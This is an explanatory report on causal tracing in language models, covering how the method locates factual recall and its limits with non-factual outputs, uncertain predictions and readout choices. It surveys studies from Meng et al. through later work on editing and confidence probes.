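# Limits of causal tracing: outputs that are not facts, entangled features and missing data

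## How causal tracing works and what it showed about facts

Causal tracing is an experimental method for finding which parts of a language model's internal computation carry the information behind an answer. The experimenter damages the input until the model loses the answer, restores one piece of the computation from the run on the undamaged input, and measures how far the model recovers the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model stores facts, such as which city a landmark is in. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that explains a model's behaviour through its internal components.

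### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so "Needle" may enter as "Need" and "le". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and revises that vector in a series of layers. The vector for a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. GPT-2 XL, the model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work, has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, which they number from 0. A prompt of seven tokens therefore produces 336 hidden states, any of which might affect the answer.

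Each layer adds two things to the hidden state it receives. The attention sublayer brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) works on each token separately. For token *i* and layer *l*, with *a* for the attention output and *m* for the MLP output, the hidden state *h* is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

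What the model computes at the words "Space Needle" cannot depend on later words, and it can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the end of the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. Causal tracing bases its measurement on these probabilities.

### Three runs of one prompt

The standard example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as written, and the experimenter records every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".

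For the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and leaves the other words alone. Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with about three times the spread of the embeddings, and repeated each trace with ten draws. The noise makes the subject unidentifiable but leaves the mention of a downtown, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

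The restored run starts from the same noisy input, but at one chosen token and layer the experimenter replaces the damaged hidden state with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the model continue. Later layers and tokens can use that clean state, while everything else is still computed from the noisy input. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, the restored state held enough information about the subject to recover the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of results, which researchers usually show as a heat map.

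Two differences summarise the runs. Write P(o) for the probability of the correct answer *o*:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here, the total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage is undone by restoring one state.

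Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.40 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The recovered share is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, 0.35 / 0.55, or about 64%. The share makes prompts comparable, since an answer that starts at a probability of 0.20 cannot lose more than 0.20, however important the restored state is. It becomes erratic when the noise barely changes the answer's probability, because the denominator is then close to zero.

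The heat map shows how much of the answer each state recovers when restored, and these shares do not add up to 100%. Restoring the last hidden state at the last token recovers the whole answer by construction, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Restoring an earlier state in the same trace can recover 64% of the answer, because the same information passes through both states.

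### What the traces of GPT-2 XL showed

Meng and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records they built for the same paper. Each record pairs a subject and a relation with the true object and a false one, and adds paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects. For the tracing experiment, they let GPT-2 XL continue these prompts and kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They sampled 1,000 of those texts, each cut off just before the answer.

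Even on these statements, which the model completes correctly, the correct token had an average probability of only 27.0% in the clean run. Noise lowered it to 8.47%, and the paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state had a large effect in two regions. The first was at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The second was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the model has not yet processed the rest of the sentence. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half of the average total effect.

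Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the two sublayers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an average indirect effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They restored ten consecutive layers at once because restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect. The comparison is therefore good evidence that MLPs matter more than attention at that token, but much weaker evidence about any one layer.

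A further experiment tested whether the MLPs at that token help compute the answer or only pass information along. The team restored a hidden state as before but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect on the answer, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. The middle MLPs apparently turn a representation of the subject into one from which the model can get the answer.

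Some individual traces differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and the end of the name hardly mattered. In one low-confidence trace, no run of MLP outputs inside the person's name stood out, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that the person might play the piano. Still, the general pattern of an early site with heavy MLP involvement also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

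Meng and colleagues hypothesised from these results that the middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output properties that the model memorised in training. On this account, the outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

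The hypothesis concerns storage in the model's permanent weights, but a trace locates information in hidden states, which exist only while the model is processing a prompt. To test the hypothesis in the weights, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It changes one weight matrix *W* in one MLP so that the vector *k* for a subject produces a new vector *v* (*Wk = v*), while changing the matrix's effect on other subjects as little as possible. For example, an edit can make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to new wordings best around layer 18, close to where the traces had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation of the hypothesis.

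### The editing test that tracing failed

That agreement was only between averages, since the average trace peaks in the middle layers and edits to those layers do well on average. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, the agreement should also hold for individual facts. For example, a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18 should be easier to edit at that layer than a fact whose trace peaks at layer 3. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found no such relationship.

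They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they computed the recovered share at each layer, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to write a false answer into the model at one layer after another, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

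ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning with a cap on how far any weight could move, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, even though there was much more left to explain. Tracing's contribution was close to its largest when the task copied the tracing experiment, so that the edit had to make the model give the true answer from an input damaged by noise.

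The result refutes an inference that many people had found natural, that a fact should be edited at the layer where its trace peaks. It also removes much of the support that successful edits seemed to give the storage hypothesis, because ROME works nearly as well at layers where the trace is weak. It does not refute the traces themselves. Hase and colleagues say that tracing helped to reveal the role of MLPs at the last subject token, and that editing at that token works better on average than editing elsewhere. They think tracing measures where information is present during processing, which is a separate matter from where it is best to edit the weights. A strong edit at one layer may override what the other layers contribute.

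In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The sets averaged about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, often with gaps, and for about four in five facts a different set of layers also worked. On their account, an edit succeeds because it hits a necessary step in the processing, which need not be where the fact is stored. They call the view that facts sit in particular MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They also acknowledge that they found the alternative routes only by intervening on the model, which may never use them in an ordinary run.

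### Activation patching and current practice

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, a technique in which an experimenter replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the state from another run. Some researchers use "causal tracing" for the noise method of Meng and colleagues, while others use it for any experiment that puts clean states into a corrupted run. Because usage varies, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises dropping the name. In this report, it means only the noise method.

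Patching can also be done without noise. The experimenter can replace "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", then look for states from the original run that push the answer from "Paris" back to "Rome" when patched in. Causal tracing copies clean states into a corrupted run, which shows which states are enough to restore the answer. Copying corrupted states into a clean run instead shows which states are needed to keep the answer. A state that is enough to restore the answer may not be needed to keep it, and vice versa.

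Heimersheim and Nanda prefer swapped prompts, partly because noise corruption is sensitive to the amount of noise. At a level only slightly below the one Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes recover the right answer on its own. Researchers who study factual recall and editing still use noise corruption, although Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that it had fallen out of use.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar early MLP site, but in models based on Qwen the early attention layers had larger effects. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied the three runs to models that fill in masked words using context from both sides, and found the same early MLP site. They also found it in a Qwen model,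 where early attention had the second-largest effect, so the two studies' results for Qwen conflict. The Qwen model that Choe and colleagues feature has 1.5 billion parameters and Park and Jo's has 7 billion, which may or may not explain the conflict. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applies the method to a model that handles speech as well as text.

Researchers differ in how they choose which layers to edit. Park and Jo cite the 2023 result and choose theirs by trying them out. *Moir* (2026), a paper on a new editing method, still picks the run of layers with the largest summed indirect effect. Some evidence supports this approach. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), the layers and word positions with higher tracing effects also gave better edits. However, that paper compared only a few configurations, and Hase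 and colleagues never denied that tracing effects and edit success can be related on average.

The layer that a causal trace identifies can change with the wording of the fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the same fact in different wordings on GPT-2 XL. "The Space Needle is located in downtown" led to layer 18, and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" led to layer 14. Three wordings about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that these are a handful of hand-picked prompts, and the layers fall in the same broad region. Still, the differences are a reason to be wary of editing a single layer based on a single trace.

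In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied models in which each layer contains many parallel MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Restoring a whole layer's expert output recovered part of the preference for the right answer in both models tested. In Qwen3-30B, one expert accounted for about half of that recovery. In Mixtral, the single expert they selected did worse than the other active experts, and the effect came from the pair that the model had used together. Successfully restoring the whole layer's expert output therefore doesn't show whether a single expert accounts for much of the effect or several produce it together.

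### Four choices behind every trace

Anyone who runs a trace has to settle four things before the model processes a single prompt.

Causal tracing needs a readout, a number that scores the model's output. Meng and colleagues used the probability of one correct token. Lu and colleagues used the difference between the model's raw scores for the true answer and for one chosen wrong answer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), defines the indirect effect in a way that allows any single number as the readout, but researchers still have to choose one that represents the behaviour under study.

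The experimenter must also choose how the corrupted input differs from the clean one, and a trace can find only states that differ between the two. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre points to states that represent the landmark, while replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" points to states that determine which property of the landmark the model retrieves. Adding noise to the subject removes everything about it at once, so the trace cannot separate the Space Needle's location from its height or fame.

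The experimenter also chooses the site, the place where a state is put back. It can be one hidden state, ten consecutive MLP outputs, a block of experts or a single expert, and the Mixtral result shows how much the conclusion can depend on this choice.

The last choice is the pool of data that supplies the prompts and the states inserted into them. Causal tracing needs little data, since each prompt provides its own clean states and the corruption is random noise. More demanding tests, such as causal scrubbing, take replacement states from many other inputs. Even for factual recall, fewer prompts are suitable than the size of CounterFact suggests. Lu and colleagues wanted prompts with one-token answers that the model clearly preferred and that noise clearly disturbed. For Mixtral, they had to go through 581 records to find 256.

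## What a trace shows when the next word is not a recalled fact

Meng and colleagues traced only prompts with a correct one-word answer that GPT-2 XL had already given. Most of the words a language model writes are not answers of this kind. The next word may be "the", a guess, or the end of a stock phrase. Tracing such text still produces a heat map, but it is much less clear how to read it.

Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, noticed that traces are less decisive, with no small group of layers standing out, when the next token involves no fact lookup or when the model is unsure of it. The evidence is thin, consisting of a few heat maps of single prompts, with no count or averages, in a post mainly about the limits of ROME edits. Thibodeau also wrote of wishing to have spent much more time on the tracing. The remark also combines two conditions that don't always occur together,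 since a model can be sure of a token that involves no fact lookup or unsure of one that does.

### Small total effects

When the model is uncertain about the next word, the total effect can be so small that a slight error in the restored probability greatly changes the recovered share, regardless of what happens inside the model. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.06 in the clean run and 0.04 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.02. If the restored probability is off by 0.01, the recovered share is off by 0.01 / 0.02, or 50 percentage points. In the Space Needle example, where the total effect was 0.55, the same error changes the share by less than two points.

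Errors of this size arise easily because the corruption is random, and a new set of noise draws gives a slightly different average. A mistake in the corrupted probability is worse because that number appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, when the restored run gives 0.05, the true share is 50%, but measuring the corrupted probability as 0.05 instead of 0.04 changes the share to 0%, and measuring it as 0.03 changes the share to 67%.

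Averaging over many prompts does not remove this problem, and the result depends on whether the effects are averaged before or after dividing. For example, a state might recover 0.35 of a total effect of 0.55 on a confident prompt and none of a total effect of 0.02 on an uncertain one. Averaging first gives an indirect effect of 0.175 and a total effect of 0.285, so the state seems to recover 61% of the answer. The uncertain prompt barely changes this figure, which is 64% for the confident prompt alone.

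Calculating each prompt's share before averaging gives the two prompts equal weight and lowers the result to 32%. This is a fairer summary of two prompts that behave differently. But giving the uncertain prompt more weight also magnifies its measurement error, and an error of 0.01 on that prompt raises the average to 57%.

Researchers usually deal with such cases by leaving them out. Park and Jo excluded facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compared models at matched levels of confidence, and Lu and colleagues applied filters that have a similar effect. This is sensible for a study of factual recall, but it also removes many of the cases that Thibodeau's remark was about.

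### Tracing a model that is guessing

A commonsense prompt can have several plausible next words. "People eat" can continue with rice, meat or bread, so the probability of any one of them doesn't measure what the model knows. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, avoided this problem by having GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL label short statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil", as true or false. The readout was then the probability of the correct label, and the three runs worked as before.

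As released, GPT-2 XL labelled statements with close to chance accuracy, getting 51.3% right on PEP3k, a dataset of physical events, and 51.9% on a dataset built from games of Twenty Questions. The heat maps were chaotic, with no localised site. Gupta and colleagues then trained the model on one or two thousand labelled statements from each dataset, which raised accuracy to 77.1% and 74.0%, and traced it again. This time the indirect effects were much larger and the maps had clear sites.

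They had expected this, because a model that performs near chance on the clean input will probably do so on the corrupted input too. Restoring any state can then recover little. The problem is again a small total effect, here across a whole task.

The sites that appeared after training were in early MLP layers, earlier than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues found for encyclopedic facts. Gupta and colleagues corrupted the subject, the verb and the object in turn, because plausibility depends on all three, and each time the early-layer effect was strongest at the last token of the corrupted word. On PEP3k, the effect peaked at layer 5 for the subject and the verb and at layer 12 for the object. A standard factual trace, which corrupts only the subject, would have missed the peaks for the verb and the object.

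The chaotic maps are harder to interpret. The extra training changed the model's weights, so it may have created the early site or strengthened something that was already there. Accuracy near 50% is also a poor guide to uncertainty. A model that answered "true" to everything with a probability of 0.9 would be confident, but it would score about half on a balanced dataset, and noise would hardly change its output. I think the safe conclusion is that a trace needs a behaviour that depends on the corrupted words.

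### Four ways to complete a prompt

GPT-2 XL can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has stored that fact or because the name looks Swedish. Counting correct answers does not separate the two cases. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) built datasets called PrISM to try to separate them, and ran causal tracing on each kind of completion. They made one dataset for each of three models, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because the models may not have memorised the same facts.

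The first of three criteria for classifying predictions is whether the model is completing a fact. The prompt must give a subject and a relation, and the predicted word must be of the right type, such as a place when the relation is birthplace. Text that doesn't meet this criterion counts as generic language modelling.

The second criterion is confidence, which Saynova and colleagues define by consistency across paraphrases of the prompt. A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, and as guesswork if it is among them for only one.

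The third criterion separates recall from heuristics, which are shortcuts based on surface cues. Saynova and colleagues looked for three cues: the answer appears inside the subject's name, the name suggests a country or city, or the model gives the same answer when "he" or "it" replaces the subject. For the heuristics set they used invented subjects, about whom the model cannot have memorised anything. For exact fact recall they required a correct and confident answer, none of the three cues, and a subject with a Wikipedia page-view score above 1,000, as a sign that the fact was probably in the training data.

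| Scenario | Example from GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL samples | Llama 2 7B samples | Llama 2 13B samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | 3,282 | 2,917 | 2,822 |
| Heuristics recall | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | 8,352 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
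| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 | 5,481 | 5,995 |

The counts include rewordings of the same fact. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 samples of exact recall come from only 191 facts, so they are less varied than 1,322 different facts would be.

The sorting is also imperfect because the filters miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects in which the filters found no cue. For instance, it connected the fictional "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Saynova and colleagues left these cases out, but the exact-recall set may still contain other predictions based on shortcuts that the filters missed.

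### Where the traces peak in each scenario

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 samples per scenario, using high-probability predictions. They computed the recovered share for each sample before averaging, and capped it between −100% and 100% so that tiny total effects would not produce extreme values.

Only exact fact recall produced the familiar clear peak at the middle-layer MLPs of the last subject token. For guesswork, the decisive states were in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. Generic text had the same late peak, and the MLPs at the last subject token were not critical. For heuristics, no token position stood out, although the last subject token mattered more than for generic text. Results from the two Llama models supported the same conclusions.

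The paper's abstract describes the heuristics result a little differently, stating that late MLPs at the last token play a critical role in both guesswork and heuristics. For heuristics, that claim rests mostly on a second experiment, in which the team decoded the outputs of intermediate layers into words and found the predicted answer in the MLP outputs at the last token. The traces partly support the claim when the heuristics are separated by type. The last token mattered more, relative to the subject, when the wording of the prompt suggested the answer than when a person's name did.

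These results strengthen the hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs recall facts in cases of genuine recall, since the peak is clearest in the samples most likely to involve memorised facts and absent from text that needs none. They also weaken the case for treating an average trace as a picture of how the model completes factual prompts in general. When Saynova and colleagues traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork samples, the middle-layer peak reappeared, although 67% of the mixture came from scenarios that show no such peak when traced separately. The peak was stronger when they averaged raw indirect effects than when they averaged shares, as expected from the arithmetic above if the recalled facts had larger total effects.

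The absence of a peak in generic text is weaker evidence than it looks. In "Benjamin later joined a number of", the next word hardly depends on who Benjamin is. When the team blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject, the probability of the predicted word fell by about 7% in generic text, compared with 40% in guesswork and 80% in exact recall. If the subject barely affects the prediction, a trace that corrupts only the subject is unlikely to find important states there. Selection also contributes to the peak in exact recall, because the filters discard prompts that yield the answer without the subject. This explains why the subject token matters in those samples, but not why the effect is in the middle layers.

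When Saynova and colleagues repeated the mixed trace with low-probability samples, in the same proportions, the states at the last token had larger effects. The differences between scenarios may therefore be partly due to how probable the answer is, even though the sorting was meant to control for confidence. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that either their measure of confidence needs work or models behave differently when probabilities are low.

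Still, individual traces contain much information about the scenario. A small neural network, given only the tracing results at three tokens, correctly classified 73% of held-out GPT-2 XL samples into the four scenarios, where chance would be 25%. It correctly classified 91% of generic text samples but only 55% of guesswork samples, confusing guesswork with heuristics and generic text.

### What the original prompts contained

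The choice of original prompts matters if a mixture can reproduce the published average. Saynova and colleagues audited the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which were the pool for the original traces. Their filters flagged 510 that the model probably completed using heuristics. In 335 of these the prompt itself suggested the answer, in 155 a person's name did, and in 20 both did. For example, the name in "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" suggests "Italy" even if the model has no information about him.

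GPT-2 XL is unlikely to have memorised the facts behind 365 of the prompts, according to the page-view measure. The filters had already flagged 172 of those. Removing the 365 and all the other prompts the filters flagged leaves about 478, or 40% of the pool, with a well-known subject and no detected shortcut.

Neither figure is a count of what the model did. A flag means only that a shortcut was available, so GPT-2 XL may still have recalled the fact. Some of the 478 may be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one suitable prompt per fact and the test for guesswork could not run. Saynova and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the original average came from a mixture.

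Some prompts, however, are plainly unsuitable. The text that GPT-2 XL added before the answer sometimes made the answer obvious. After "professionally plays the sport of ice", the model can predict "hockey" without any information about the athlete. In eight cases the added text included a "not". For example, the dataset lists "medicine" as the correct answer to a prompt about a field in which a medical association does *not* have expertise.

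Many of the same problems showed up in the total effects. For 22 prompts, noise on the subject made the answer more probable, and 18 of those had wording that suggested the answer. For another 37, noise lowered the probability by less than 40%. The total effect can be small even when the model gives "hockey" a very high probability. A small total effect is therefore a reason to check the prompt, and it may also mean that the model gave the answer a low probability to begin with.

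### How far Thibodeau's remark holds

Thibodeau wrote that tracing a token that is not a fact will not show decisive layers containing factual knowledge. PrISM's results support this if it means only that the middle-layer peak is missing, as it is for both generic text and guesswork. If it means that the whole heat map is flat, it is wrong for both, because their traces have a strong peak in the late layers at the last token. The remark fits heuristics best, where the model answers confidently without looking up a stored fact about the subject, and no position stands out in the trace.

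Memorised phrases are a clearer exception. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, a write-up that began as a course project replicating causal tracing, compares about 40 prompts on GPT-2 XL. Some require the model only to finish a familiar string, such as ".co.uk" or the digits of pi, and others to recall a fact, such as the capital of Wales. The familiar strings also gave clear traces. For ".co.", the effect of restoring a state fell sharply at the corrupted token and rose at the last token at about the same layer.

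The traces differed in timing. Information from the corrupted token reached the last token at around layers 7 to 13 for strings like ".co.uk", layers 15 to 22 for stock English phrases, and layers 25 to 35 for facts. The sample was small, and the noise level was about five times the original. According to the write-up, the stock phrases were also easier for GPT-2 XL than the facts, so confidence may explain some of the difference. The results are still enough to show that a trace can be decisive when the output is not a fact.

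A decisive pattern can also appear when the answer is false. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave 12,293 factual prompts to two newer models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and sorted the wrong answers by how strongly each depended on the subject. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association between him and the city, while a model that says an obscure person was born in Portland may be drawing on very little. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 wrong answers that depended strongly on the subject and 7,381 wrong answers that did not.

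Cheang and colleagues damaged the model's internal states or blocked attention, rather than restoring clean states, and measured how far the output changed. The states that mattered for correct answers also mattered for wrong answers based on an association. The effects were much weaker throughout for the other wrong answers. This evidence is partly circular, because the team had used attention blocking to sort the wrong answers. But damaging the states at the subject and at the last token, which played no part in the sorting, gave the same result.

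The same study gives a reason for caution about treating page views as a sign of memorised facts. Wrong answers based on an association rose from 1% of answers for the least popular group of subjects to 14% for the most popular. A subject's popularity suggests that the model has learned something about it, but not necessarily the fact in the prompt.

Park and Jo found that low confidence alone does not eliminate the early site. They split the correct answers of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by clean probability. Among answers with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, restoring states at the early site still recovered up to 71% of the lost probability in LLaMA and 84% in Qwen. Among answers above 0.9, the figures were 86% and 93%. In both models, the peak stayed in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token at both confidence levels.

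The lowest of those groups held only 36 facts for LLaMA and 53 for Qwen, and each answer in them was still the model's first choice. A model can recall a fact and still spread its probability over several ways of continuing the sentence, so a low probability does not show that it lacks the fact. Park and Jo also took their facts from the pool of 1,209 prompts that Saynova and colleagues had audited, and kept those that each model answered correctly, without checking for shortcuts. The audit's counts apply to GPT-2 XL and may differ for newer models, but all of them can still use shortcuts such as predicting "hockey" after "ice".

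## Measuring uncertainty instead of one answer's probability

A low probability for the correct word does not show that the model lacks the fact, so tracing uncertainty requires a different measure. The experimenter still does the clean, corrupted and restored runs, but computes this measure from each one instead of the word's probability.

### What each readout measures

Most readouts start from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary. If *z* is a token's logit, its probability is

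$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, such as "rice" and "bread" after "People eat". In the corrupted run, each has a probability of 0.20, and six other words share the remaining 0.60 equally. Restoring one state raises A and B to 0.45 each, leaving 0.10 for the other six words. The clean run gives the same probabilities as the restored run.

| Readout | Formula | Corrupted | Restored | Change |
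|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | $P(A)$ | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| Logit difference | $z_A - z_B = \ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the set S = {A, B} | $\sum_{k \in S} P(k)$ | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k P(k) \log_2 P(k)$ | 2.92 bits | 1.63 bits | −1.29 bits |
| KL divergence from the clean run | $\sum_k P_{\text{clean}}(k) \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(k)}{P(k)}$ | 0.79 bits | 0 bits | −0.79 bits |

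The restored state matters, but the logit difference between "rice" and "bread" would show no effect because the state raises both logits equally. That measure is suitable for studying why the model predicts one food over the other, but it misses how the model narrows its predictions to food.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, regardless of which words receive it. If the restored state had raised two wrong answers to 0.45 each, the entropy would have fallen by the same 1.29 bits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares every word's probability with its value in the clean run, so it would have risen in that case. But it also reflects unimportant changes, such as a shift in probability from "the" to "a".

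A probe works differently. It is a small classifier that takes a hidden state *h* and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. What the output means depends on the labels, so the example above does not fix its value.

When readouts disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each component of a transformer adds a vector to the hidden state, and the logits are close to a linear function of that state. A component that adds 2 to one answer's logit therefore changes the logit difference by 2, regardless of what the other components add. Its effect on the answer's probability depends on the initial probability. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.002 to about 0.015, and a probability of 0.50 to 0.88.

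The logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted prompt often makes the model favour a particular wrong answer, and an intervention that simply damages the model will weaken that preference. The difference then moves towards the right answer even though the intervention has restored nothing, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately. They also warn against using accuracy or rank to search for important components. These readouts change only when an answer crosses a threshold, so the component that happens to push it across appears responsible for the whole change. Computing several readouts takes little extra compute once the model has run, and agreement among them is better evidence than any one alone.

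### Scoring a set of valid answers

Some tasks have so many right answers that no single token, or pair of tokens, can represent the behaviour. In an early example, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 is valid. Writing YY for the last two digits of the start year and *p* for the probability of each possible ending *y*, they used the readout

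$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \leq YY} p_y$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 Small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences. However, a model that always output 99 would get a perfect score without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added the cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after YY minus the probability of the year just before it. Such a model would score zero on this measure at almost every start year, while GPT-2 Small averaged 0.06.

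To find the components responsible, they swapped the start year for one ending in 01 and gave the swapped input to only selected parts of the model. Attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. When only these components received the real start year, the probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of its original value. When all the other components received the real start year instead, the difference was −0.366.

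The cutoff sharpness rose from 0.06 to 0.08 in the first of those two tests. The selected components therefore recover most of the original behaviour on one measure and exceed it on the other, so the 89% applies to one way of scoring the task rather than to the task as a whole.

Summing probabilities works here because the experimenter can list every valid ending in advance, which is rarely possible for an open question. The sum measures only how much probability falls on valid endings, so a very uncertain model that divides its probability among forty later years gets the same score as one that puts all its probability on 1745.

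### Tracing a confidence probe

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the answer's probability with a confidence probe. They argue that token probabilities mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. For example, nearly all of a model's probability may fall on answers that name the same squirrel, but be split between those that begin with "The" and those that begin with "Eastern".

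Their probe estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. For each question they sampled 32 answers from the model, checked them against the accepted answers, and recorded the share that were right. They then trained the probe to predict this share from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. If the model gets a question right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47.

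Teplica and colleagues asked whether the same parts of a model produce both the answer and the information about confidence, an idea they call the shared circuits hypothesis. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For the tracing experiment, they turned CounterFact prompts into questions, randomly sampled 100, and used a probe trained on the TriviaQA dataset. They corrupted each prompt by replacing the subject's embeddings with zeros instead of adding noise.

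In every run they recorded *m*, the probability of the first token of the correct answer, and *p*, the probe's output. The hypothesis predicts that restoring a state recovers the same share of both:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If a state recovers half of the lost probability, for example, it should also recover half of the lost confidence. Teplica and colleagues scored this prediction by R², the proportion of the variation in *m* across sites that the prediction explains. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value means predicting the average every time would have done better. R² was above 0.6 in most cases. They also shuffled the sites 1,000 times for each question, and the real arrangement did better than chance at the 5% level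 in 403 of 414 tests.

The match was not exact. Restoring a state usually changed the probe's output more than it changed the answer, and attention often carried the two kinds of information to the last token in different layers. In one odd case, the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" pushed the probability of the correct answer, also "Google", below its value in the corrupted run but raised the probe's confidence. Teplica and colleagues suggest that a mechanism in the model discourages it from copying words from the question.

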